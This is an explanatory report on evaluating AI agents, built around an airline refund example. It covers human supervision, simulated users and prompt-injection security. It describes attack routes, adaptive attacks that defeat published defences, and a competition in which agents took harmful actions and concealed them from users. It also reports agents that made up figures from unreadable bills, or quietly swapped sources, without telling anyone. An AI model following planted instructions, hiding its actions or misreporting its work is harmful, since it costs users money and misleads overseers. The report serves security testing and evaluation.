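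To test whether an agent resumes correctly after an interruption, the evaluator stops it just after it has paid a passenger's refund but before it has updated its task record, restarts it, and counts the payments. Ding and colleagues describe research in which a restarted agent worded its request slightly differently, so the outside service treated it as new and carried it out again. The evaluator should also change something during the interruption, for example by having the passenger withdraw the request or letting a supervisor's approval expire.

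Published evidence on recovery is scarce. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 with undoing decisions based on it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Their collection doesn't include every relevant work, but they searched specifically for work on recovery and related controls, so the shortage is probably real.

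## Does human supervision make up for an agent's errors?

If an airline can't eliminate its refund agent's mistakes, it can have a person supervise the agent. Testing the agent alone doesn't measure how much this supervision helps, because that depends on which of the agent's decisions the person sees and how many of the bad ones they stop in time.

### The backstop argument

Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review can make up for some unreliability, so the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. When AI assists somebody's work, as a coding assistant does, that person reviews and edits the output before it takes effect. They filter out bad output, so an inconsistent suggestion is annoying but not dangerous, and moderate reliability may be enough. When an agent works unattended, its output is the final action and every error becomes a real failure.

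The first half of this argument assumes that a person reviews each output and catches the errors. Rabanser and colleagues offer no data on how many errors reviewers catch. They note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability, but this only shows that programmers find them worth using. Code is also unusually easy to check, because programmers can compile it and run tests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agents it studied have no such quick signal of whether their output is correct. For example, people may discover the mistakes of an AI agent working in insurance only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

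The uplift trials also give reason to doubt that reviewers catch errors reliably, since beginners in the biology laboratory seemed to lack the knowledge to notice the models' wrong DNA sequences. If reviewers miss many errors, assistive systems need to be more reliable than the argument suggests. The half of the argument about unattended agents still holds, because it doesn't depend on reviewers.

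### How much reviewers can add

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and would get 800 right on its own. It sends reviewers 300 hard cases, of which it would get only half right, and it gets 650 of the other 700 right. If the reviewers decide 90% of their cases correctly, they add 270 correct decisions, and the overall accuracy is 92%. If they decide only 70% correctly, they add 210, and the overall accuracy is 86%.

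Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the reliability of an agent and its reviewers together as

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the agent settles alone, $a$ is its success rate on those cases, and $a_h$ is the success rate of the cases that go to review. In the first example,

$$R = 0.70 \times 0.929 + 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.92$$

Perfect reviewers would bring the total only to 95%, because 50 wrong refunds never reach them.

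The reviewers' success rate depends on the errors they correct and on the good decisions they spoil. If the agent is right in a share $q$ of the reviewed cases, and reviewers correct a share $d$ of its errors but spoil a share $f$ of its correct decisions, then

$$a_h = q\,(1-f) + (1-q)\,d$$

With $q$ at 50% and $f$ at 4%, reviewers have to correct 84% of the errors to raise the success rate $a_h$ to 90%, and 44% to raise it to 70%. If they approved everything, $a_h$ would stay at 50% and the total at 80%, so the airline would pay for 300 reviews with no improvement.

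The result also depends on which cases the reviewers see. If the airline picked 300 requests at random for review, the same two groups of reviewers would bring the total to only about 84% and 82%, because most of those cases would already be right.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt, or review the finished work. An evaluator needs the same five measurements for each role, but what they measure depends on the role.

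| Measurement | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of bad requests the person refuses | Share of bad runs the person stops before harm occurs | Share of wrong results the person corrects |
| Sound actions blocked | Share of good requests the person refuses | Share of good runs the person stops | Share of correct results the person changes or rejects |
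| Time spent | Seconds per request, plus the agent's waiting time | Hours of attention, including hours in which nothing goes wrong | Minutes per case |
| Time to intervene | From the request to the decision | From the first visible sign of trouble to the stop | From the agent's action to the correction |
| Damage before intervention | Harm from actions that never triggered a request | Harm between the error and the stop | Harm from the whole run, including what others did because of it |

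Human approval can prevent a wrong payment if the approver has enough information to judge it. A request to "refund 300 euros to the original card" looks reasonable on its own. The approver will know to refuse it only if they also see that the fare is non-refundable, so the evaluator is testing the approval screen as well as the agent.

A supervisor who watches has to be fast. If the agent makes $r$ payments an hour, a share $e$ of them are wrong, each wrong payment loses $\ell$ euros and the supervisor needs $T$ hours to notice and stop the agent, the expected damage is

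$$D = r\,e\,\ell\,T$$

If an agent makes 80 payments an hour, 10% of them are wrong and each wrong one loses 200 euros, a supervisor who reacts after 15 minutes allows 400 euros of losses, while one who reads the log at the end of an eight-hour day allows 12,800. The later check may still be good enough for payments the airline can recall.

To measure how many errors people catch, an evaluator has to know which actions were wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant errors. These should be about as rare as real ones, because supervisors who find a fault in every second request will read more carefully than they do at work. If one request in 100 is bad, an evaluator who wants 50 bad requests has to show people 5,000 requests in total.

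The three roles also call for different experiments. Chatrath and colleagues point out that reviewing finished work doesn't change what the agent did, so evaluators can record each run once and try many review rules on the recordings. An approval or interruption changes what happens next, so testing it requires live runs with a supervisor or a stand-in. If a supervisor refuses a payment, for example, the agent may look up the fare again, offer a voucher or try to make the same payment another way, and a recording of an uninterrupted run can't show which.

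An airline might have staff approve refunds before they are issued and others review them afterward. If approvers stop 60% of wrong refunds and reviewers find 50% of the rest, 20% get past both. But an error plausible enough to fool an approver may also fool a reviewer, so the evaluator should measure how many of the errors that approvers missed are found by reviewers.

### How often people approve, and how often they interrupt

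People refuse very few of the actions that coding agents ask to take. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), a blog post citing Anthropic data, reports that users of Claude Code approved 97% of prompts for individual commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. Both figures are second-hand and may cover different periods or kinds of request.

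A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that these confirmation dialogs are rubber stamps, as the blog post calls them. Users who refuse 3% of requests could be catching every bad one, and refusing a few good ones, if 1% of requests are bad, but they catch at most three in five if 5% are bad. An evaluator who knows how many requests were bad can use the approval rate to set an upper limit on the share of errors caught, but not to determine the actual share.

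Many users stop approving individual actions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give agents, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its models through other software. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.)

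Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with users letting the agent proceed and stepping in when something seems unusual. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some interruptions replace refusals. Someone may also interrupt to add a forgotten detail rather than to correct a mistake. Finally, Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, according to the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so part of the rise may come from users setting up the product the way they prefer.

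Turn length limits what a supervisor can do. According to an anonymous summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Someone who needs a minute to notice an error would be too late in more than half of turns. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people are likely to read every line for that long.

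The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic attributes the growth largely to users' increasing trust rather than to sudden gains in ability. It also concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them. The usage data don't show whether more independence would be wise, because they record when people stepped in but not how many errors people missed. For the refund agent, an evaluator would need both this kind of log and a check of the payments that supervisors allowed.

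### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Many organisations would rather review only the cases an agent is likely to get wrong, because reviewing every case costs about as much as doing the work by hand. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built READY to find out how much review an agent needs to reach a given reliability.

Researchers tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and any verdict with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the whole system's reliability was at least 76%.

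Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly, as no clinicians took part in the study. They then calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent would still qualify.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone (first half) | Cases sent to review | Lower end of reliability | Lowest sufficient reviewer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
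| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.68 to GPT-5.4's 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Across the 16 agents, discrimination was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so an airline can't infer it from a benchmark score.

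GLM-5.2 is as accurate as Opus 5 but does not qualify, even with perfect reviewers, because its threshold sends them too few cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold at which it qualifies sends every verdict to clinicians, leaving no case for the agent to settle by itself.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, three of the 15 agents that qualified (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3) fall short with their existing thresholds. Sending reviewers more cases may not fix this. To leave a safety margin, the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time can't reach that even if they review every case, so the unreviewed verdicts would have to raise the average. Based on the published figures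 for the first half, reviewing the 50% of cases where each agent is least confident would bring only four of the 16 systems to 81%.

A single success rate for reviewers is probably too simple as well. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases an agent sends to review may be harder than average. If reviewers also find those cases harder, their success rate on all cases will overstate how well they do on the ones they are sent. An airline should therefore measure its reviewers on the refunds its agent would send them.

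### Using experts before deployment instead of during it

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, have experts judge a sample of answers before deployment, and use those judgements to decide which later answers can go out unreviewed. One model writes an answer, and a second scores it and gives feedback. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a limit. An answer that passes goes out without review, and a task with no passing answer goes to an expert.

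Raising the limit on attempts can only increase the share of answers that pass, but those answers may be worse. A wrong answer about a financial report might cite the wrong year and still get a high score on the fourth attempt. Cho and Sun therefore test each combination of passing score and attempt limit against the experts' verdicts. If a rule's error rate equals the tolerance $\alpha$, and experts find $B$ errors among $R$ answers that the rule would release, the probability of so few errors is

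$$p = P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(R, \alpha) \le B\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(R,\alpha)$ is the number of errors in $R$ independent answers that each have a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. They approve a rule only if $p$ is small enough, with a correction for testing many rules at once. For one rule, a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, experts would have to find no errors in 59 answers, or at most one in 93.

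On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that could be released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, within the 5% tolerance. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded that tolerance or released no more than 1.3% of tasks.

This method counts an answer as correct if the expert says it is. If experts overlook 30% of errors and raise no false alarms, a rule that appears to meet a 5% tolerance could have a true error rate of about 7%. Careful reviewers are therefore as necessary before use as during it, although a few experts with plenty of time may be easier to find than a large staff that stays attentive all year.

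### Supervision in deployed agents

Most developers don't leave their agents unattended for long. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on human intervention, 68% ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 16 of which followed a workflow that developers had laid out beforehand.

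Pan and colleagues found that developers call reliability their main difficulty but are still able to use agents because they restrict what the agents can do. One agent that investigates software failures can read production systems but not change them, and engineers act on its reports. Others write only to a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a system), where automatic checks run before any change goes live. About half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before customers see them.

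Stopping after ten steps also limits how far errors can accumulate. At 98% accuracy per step and with independent errors, 82% of ten-step runs contain no mistakes, compared with 36% of 50-step runs. Nearly one ten-step run in five still contains a mistake for the person to find, and the survey doesn't measure how many of these mistakes people find.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that only 2.8% of the public n8n workflows studied required a person's approval, because the two studies cover different things. Tang and colleagues examined published templates, while Pan and colleagues asked people, many reached through their own professional networks, who run systems for real users. "Intervention" is also broader than approval. If an agent answers in four steps and waits for the user's next question, a developer could reasonably report four steps before a person intervened,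 even though nobody checked the answer.

People also do much of the evaluation. Of 31 deployed systems, 74% relied on human checks of the output and 52% on a model as judge. In two of the interviewed teams, a judge model rates its confidence in each response, and experts read the responses with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. An airline should also check a random sample, because otherwise it would never learn the error rate among refunds that nobody reviews, which is $1-a$ in the formula above.

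### When checking takes longer than doing the work

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded 48 freelancers and several AI agents doing 16 office tasks, such as analysing data or designing a company's web page. The freelancers could use any tools. Those who used AI for single steps, such as asking for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI. Those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower. The researchers attribute this slowdown partly to time spent checking and repairing the AI's output.

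About 12 of the 48 recordings involved AI, and three quarters of those used it only for single steps, so the slowdown comes from about three people. Participants also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise may have been more likely to hand over everything. The figures are too weak to predict how much time an airline would lose, but they do show why an evaluator should time the checking as well as the agent, since the agents alone finished their tasks in 88% less time than people.

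The recordings also show why reviewers can find an agent's errors hard to catch. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who opens only the spreadsheet sees nothing wrong. Another agent failed to read a company report that the user had supplied and searched the web for a replacement. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mention such departures, which makes it hard for a person watching their messages to know when to step in.

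The refund agent's supervisor needs to see the evidence behind each decision, such as the fare conditions and payment record, alongside the agent's summary. An evaluator can measure how much this evidence helps by giving half of the reviewers only the summary and the other half both the summary and the records. The second group will probably catch more errors but take longer, and the airline can then decide whether catching those errors justifies the extra time.

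People can also do the steps an agent is bad at, instead of checking everything afterwards. In one demonstration, an agent failed a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. After a person collected the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. This is a single example, and this approach requires somebody to know in advance where the agent will fail.

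### People who cannot check the output

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, argue that blind and visually impaired people often have no practical way to check what an AI system tells them. If a system describes a street crossing as clear, a blind user can't look to confirm this before stepping into the road, and listening to a long explanation takes attention away from the traffic. Mistakes about a medicine label or a payment can also do serious harm.

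The paper's evidence comes from a review of 417 earlier publications, which yielded 778 examples of tasks in which technology helps blind people. Of these examples, 35% concern reading and text and 34% concern mobility and safety. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are only a rough guide to what blind people need. The paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often users miss errors.

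Its argument still exposes a gap in the claim that human supervision is a backstop for an agent's errors. The crossing assistant looks like an assistive system because it only talks and the user decides whether to walk. But a user with no independent evidence makes that decision without being able to check the description, so an error in it passes straight into the action, as it would with an unattended agent. Evaluators should hold such a system to the reliability they would require if it acted alone.

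Sighted people can be in the same position. A clerk without access to the payment records can't verify an agent's claim that it paid the refund, and a passenger who doesn't know the fare rules can't tell whether the agent described them correctly.

Hu and colleagues want evaluations to give credit for declining to answer, or asking for more evidence, when the system doesn't know enough. They cite a test of walking directions over short distances in which an older version of ChatGPT often gave incorrect guidance, though for some questions the right response was to recognise that the evidence was insufficient. A score that treats "I can't tell" and a wrong direction as equally bad would hide this difference. Their other criteria include whether the user can verify an answer and recover from a mistake. An evaluator would have to test both with the people who will use the system, because a sighted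 tester can check a description at a glance.

### Simulated users, and tests in which the user acts too

A refund agent usually has to talk to the passenger, and evaluators can't recruit a real passenger for each of several thousand runs. They often use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the passenger. The evaluator gives this model a goal and some details, such as a booking reference and a willingness to accept a voucher, and the model replies to whatever the agent writes. The τ-bench airline tasks use such conversations.

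In τ²-bench, the user can act as well. In many real cases, the agent can't finish the job alone. The refund agent might need the passenger to confirm a new card in the airline's app, which only the passenger can do. The agent has to work out what the passenger has already done, give instructions they can follow and check whether the step worked. Both can change the state, so a failed run may be the agent's fault or the passenger's.

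An evaluator can separate the two by running the same tasks again with the agent in control of both sides. If the agent confirms the card when it can press the button itself but fails when it has to guide somebody else, its weakness is communication. The evaluator should also read the failed runs to check whether the simulated passenger acted against its instructions.

Simulated users are poor evidence about real users until someone has compared the two. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did not predict real people's failures. Small changes in how users write can also matter, as they did in the experiments with purchasing projects when a model reworded the users' messages.

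Simulated supervisors raise a further problem, because a model playing the approver may read its four-hundredth request as carefully as its first, which a tired person won't. A test with a simulated approver can show whether the agent handles a refusal properly, but not how often a real approver would refuse. Chatrath and colleagues require evaluators to record who or what played the user and the supervisor, how each was configured and what each could do, so that readers can at least tell what kind of evidence they have.

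The airline could check its simulated passengers by having real people carry out a sample of the same tasks. Matching average scores wouldn't be enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The evaluator should also compare which tasks fail, how often passengers leave out their booking reference, and whether two versions of the agent rank in the same order. If the ranking is the same, simulated passengers are good enough for choosing between those versions, even when the success rate with real passengers is lower.

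## How does exposure to attack change the evaluation of an agent?

An attacker chooses what an agent reads, watches what happens and tries again, whereas tool faults and reworded requests reach the agent by chance. An agent that handles 95% of ordinary refund requests correctly may still fail every time someone uses the right wording.

Prompt injection threatens both refund systems, but a clerk reviews the assistant's letter before it is sent, while the agent can issue a payment immediately. If 10% of attacks mislead the assistant and clerks miss one bad draft in five, 2% of attacks lead to a wrong letter. If attacks mislead the agent at the same rate, up to 10% can lead to a wrong payment.

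An assistant has two defences against planted instructions, the model that drafts the document and the person who checks it, and a test of the model alone covers only the first. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports how often planted instructions altered compliance documents that five models generated. The attacks worked 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and more than 83% against three small open-weight models. Four kinds of planted instruction worked at most 5% of the time on Sonnet 5, so other kinds must have worked far more often. How much harm the altered documents would do depends on whether somebody checks them.

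### Routes into an agent

Kim and colleagues classify the ways to attack an agent by the access an attacker needs. Someone outside the system can plant text in a web page, but writing to the agent's memory requires much deeper access.

| Route | Refund example | What a test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A passenger's message contains a false instruction from the airline | Requests with planted instructions |
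| Retrieved documents | An attached medical certificate contains text addressed to the agent | Planted text in every source that outsiders can edit |
| Data values | A form gives a false account number and no instruction at all | False values that look ordinary |
| Tools | A tool from another company has a misleading description | Altered descriptions and results |
| Memory | A note saved in one conversation changes a later one | One session for the planting and another for the later request |
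| Other agents | An agent that reads email passes planted text to the agent that pays | The whole group, with only the first agent exposed |

Defences that search for suspicious instructions can miss false data values, which contain no instructions. The timing of a test matters when an agent has memory, because an attack will appear to have failed if the evaluator ends the test with the session in which a false note entered memory. *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources, found that attackers often plant material long before it takes effect, and in a different component from the one it affects (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026).

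Many safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes safety training that mostly uses single requests. The model passes if it refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones.

In a prompt injection attack, the person giving the task may be asking for something entirely proper. If a clerk tells the agent to process a passenger's claim, the agent should process it and ignore any instructions planted in the attachments. A refusal test doesn't measure this because it contains no attachments. The attacker's goal may also look harmless, since paying refunds is the agent's normal work. Reflection's training also includes some prompt-injection tasks, for which the judge receives the unsafe action as well as the conversation.

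### Three measures of security

Evaluators need three measures to describe how an agent performs under attack:

- *Task success without attack* is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task when nobody interferes.
- *Task success under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which it still completes that task.
- *Attack success* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

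The last two don't have to add up to 100%. An agent can pay the refund a passenger is owed and also pay a second one to an attacker, or it can stop work and do neither. Here are invented results for five agents, on requests where the passenger is owed a refund:

| Agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 90% | 85% | 20% |
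| B | 90% | 85% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 45% | 2% |
| D | 47% | 45% | 2% |

The agent that does nothing is the best of the five if attack success is the only measure. A and B differ only in attack success, and A is the one that loses money. B and C differ only in task success under attack. C rarely pays attackers, but they can stop it from serving passengers. C and D look the same under attack, but D performs poorly even without one, while C needs a better way to carry on after it notices something suspicious.

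Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a widely used benchmark that tests both an agent's usefulness and its resistance to planted instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, by contrast, reports attack success without checking whether the models' normal output was correct, so a model could score well by producing useless documents.

### Judging the action

As with ordinary refunds, evaluators have to judge an attack by the tool calls and the resulting records, because an agent may refuse a refund in writing after paying it. The agent's reply to the user is worth measuring separately, since a misleading reply can delay discovery.

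*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that tested whether attacks could make agents take harmful actions and conceal them from the user. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the reply concealed it.

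This definition makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as successful 8.5% of the time, but the model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had a headline rate of 0.5% but took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures matter more to an airline, because it loses the money whether or not the agent admits to the payment.

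Strict matching of actions can also hide failures. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the values the attacker wanted, and every number has to match. Under that rule, an agent that sent an attacker 299 euros instead of 300 would be scored as having resisted the attack. The rule prevents accidental matches, but an airline would do better to count any payment the passenger isn't owed as a failure.

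### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails can usually try again and needs only one success, so pass@k applies, with the attacker making the attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. An agent that resists 90% of single attacks therefore offers little protection if a passenger can send ten messages.

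Real attack attempts aren't independent, as an early government exercise showed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

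If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed on each task. The success rate after 25 attempts was lower, which means that some tasks were much harder for the attacker than others. For example, if four tasks succeeded 71% of the time and a fifth never did, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25, because extra attempts help only where the agent has a weakness to find.

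The competition results show the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13 (35%), so some scenarios must have been much harder than others or have drawn fewer attempts. Success rates of 0.5% per attempt and 35% per scenario give very different impressions of the same model, so evaluators should report both, along with the number of attempts allowed.

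### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In the CAISI exercise, the strongest existing attack on AgentDojo's office tasks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for the model being tested, and tried them on other tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, although the testers had not designed them for those. The model is long out of date, but the exercise shows that an agent can usually resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

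Published defences can fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's restrictions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

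Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. With these defences in place, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack method seemed most promising for each defence, so their figures don't rank the defences. The figures do show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security.

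Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because an airline, for example, can run the same set on every version of its agent to see whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat, partly because most researchers, according to Kurakin and colleagues, withhold their attack software for fear of misuse. But a claim that an agent is secure needs a test in which the attacker knows about the defence and can respond to it.

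### Results from 2026

The Gray Swan competition is an adaptive test with human attackers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models released in 2025 and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. General ability was a poor predictor of security. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically non-significant correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion and suggests that companies compare the security of models before choosing one.

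Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded on the strongest. Testing a strong model with attacks collected against weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is.

Attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who cite Google's October safety report on Gemini 4. These low rates may partly come from training on similar material. Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks on their own models, and Reflection's report lists Gray Swan as a source of prompt-injection training tasks. Such training is sensible, but it makes the competition's old attacks a weaker test of how a model will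 handle new ones.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human attackers with cooperating AI agents that could query the target model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attack succeeds if the agent records certain vital signs in a health app. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model might reject a harmful action only because it recognises the harm, but still follow other planted instructions. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

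| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator who used only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was perfectly secure in these scenarios. With the strongest attacker, the result depended on when the evaluator stopped. When the strongest attacker started with no stored strategies but could save what worked in earlier scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance after 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%. A resistance score therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes the attacker, including its model, its number of queries and what it could learn between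 scenarios.

The researchers switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, so these figures describe the models rather than finished products. In a separate test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That result isn't comparable with the table, because the attacker, the scenarios and the number of queries all differed. The study is also a company's test of its own models. With 100 scenarios, the true rate for Gemini 4 Argon, measured at 66%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 75%.

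Testing with harmless attack goals could make models look worse than they would against obvious theft. These goals may still be more realistic for a refund agent, since an undeserved refund looks much like a deserved one, so the agent can't rely on recognising harm.

### ASEval and automated tests of whole trajectories

Competitions are slow and people cannot read every trajectory, so Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) built *ASEval* to automate writing, running and judging security tests. Language models first generate an ordinary task with several user messages and a set of files. Another model call then alters the task to create a security risk, such as a leaked password or a false memory entry. The software runs each case in a fresh, isolated container, which it then discards. A judge model checks the entire trajectory to determine whether the agent took the unsafe action.

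The resulting set has 2,254 cases, of which 742 are ordinary tasks and 1,512 contain an attack. Ma and colleagues ran them on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to files and commands, using 11 underlying models. They ran each attack three times. With established injection techniques, the agents took the unsafe action in at least one of the three runs in 22.9% of cases on average. With attacks designed for agents, such as ones spread over several messages or hidden in files, they did so at least once in 47.4% of cases and in all three runs in 21.8%. A single run per case would have missed some failures, but many were repeatable.

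To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 200 trajectories without seeing its verdicts. In seven cases, the two disagreed on whether the attack had succeeded, with the judge raising five false alarms and missing two real successes. Of the judge's alarms, 90.6% were correct, and it found 96.0% of the real successes, which gives a combined F1 score of 93.2%.

The judge is accurate enough to show that an agent fails in a third of cases, but it is less reliable for measuring very secure agents. Of the 147 trajectories that the judge cleared, two (1.4%) contained a successful attack. If the same error rates held for an agent with 2% of its runs flagged, the true rate of successful attacks would be about 3%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two misses. Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the attacks and served as the judge, so the annotator's check is the only independent evidence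 on the verdicts.

Success rates varied widely by route. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded in at least one run in 51.3% of cases, compared with 40.9% for attacks in a single user message and 13.6% for attacks through a single file or tool result. Nearly half of the attack cases put the planted text in a single user message. This could overstate the danger from outsiders for a personal assistant, whose user is normally its owner. These cases are realistic for the airline's agent, which takes messages from passengers the airline has no reason to trust.

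ASEval covers two of the three security measures. Most agents completed more than 90% of the ordinary tasks, and GPT-5.4, among the most secure, completed 85%. Ma and colleagues don't report how often agents finished the user's task during an attack, so an agent that abandoned the task at the first sign of an attack would not be penalised. ASEval's software can write new attacks quickly, but it doesn't revise them to get past a particular defence.

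### The attacker's costs and the value of the target

Most of these tests estimate how often an attack works and leave out whether anybody would bother to try it. An attack is worth trying, on average, if

$$p\,g > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt, $g$ is the attacker's gain and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. At a success rate of 0.5%, a 300-euro refund is worth 1.50 euros per attempt. That is attractive if an attempt costs only the time to send a message, and unattractive if each attempt requires a new 60-euro ticket. The airline could therefore discourage attackers by limiting the number of requests per booking, even if the model itself became no harder to mislead.

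Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave out the cost of an attack. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all. They suggest efficiency as a subject for later work. The number of queries that Kurakin and colleagues allow is a rough measure of effort, but it doesn't show how much an attack would cost.

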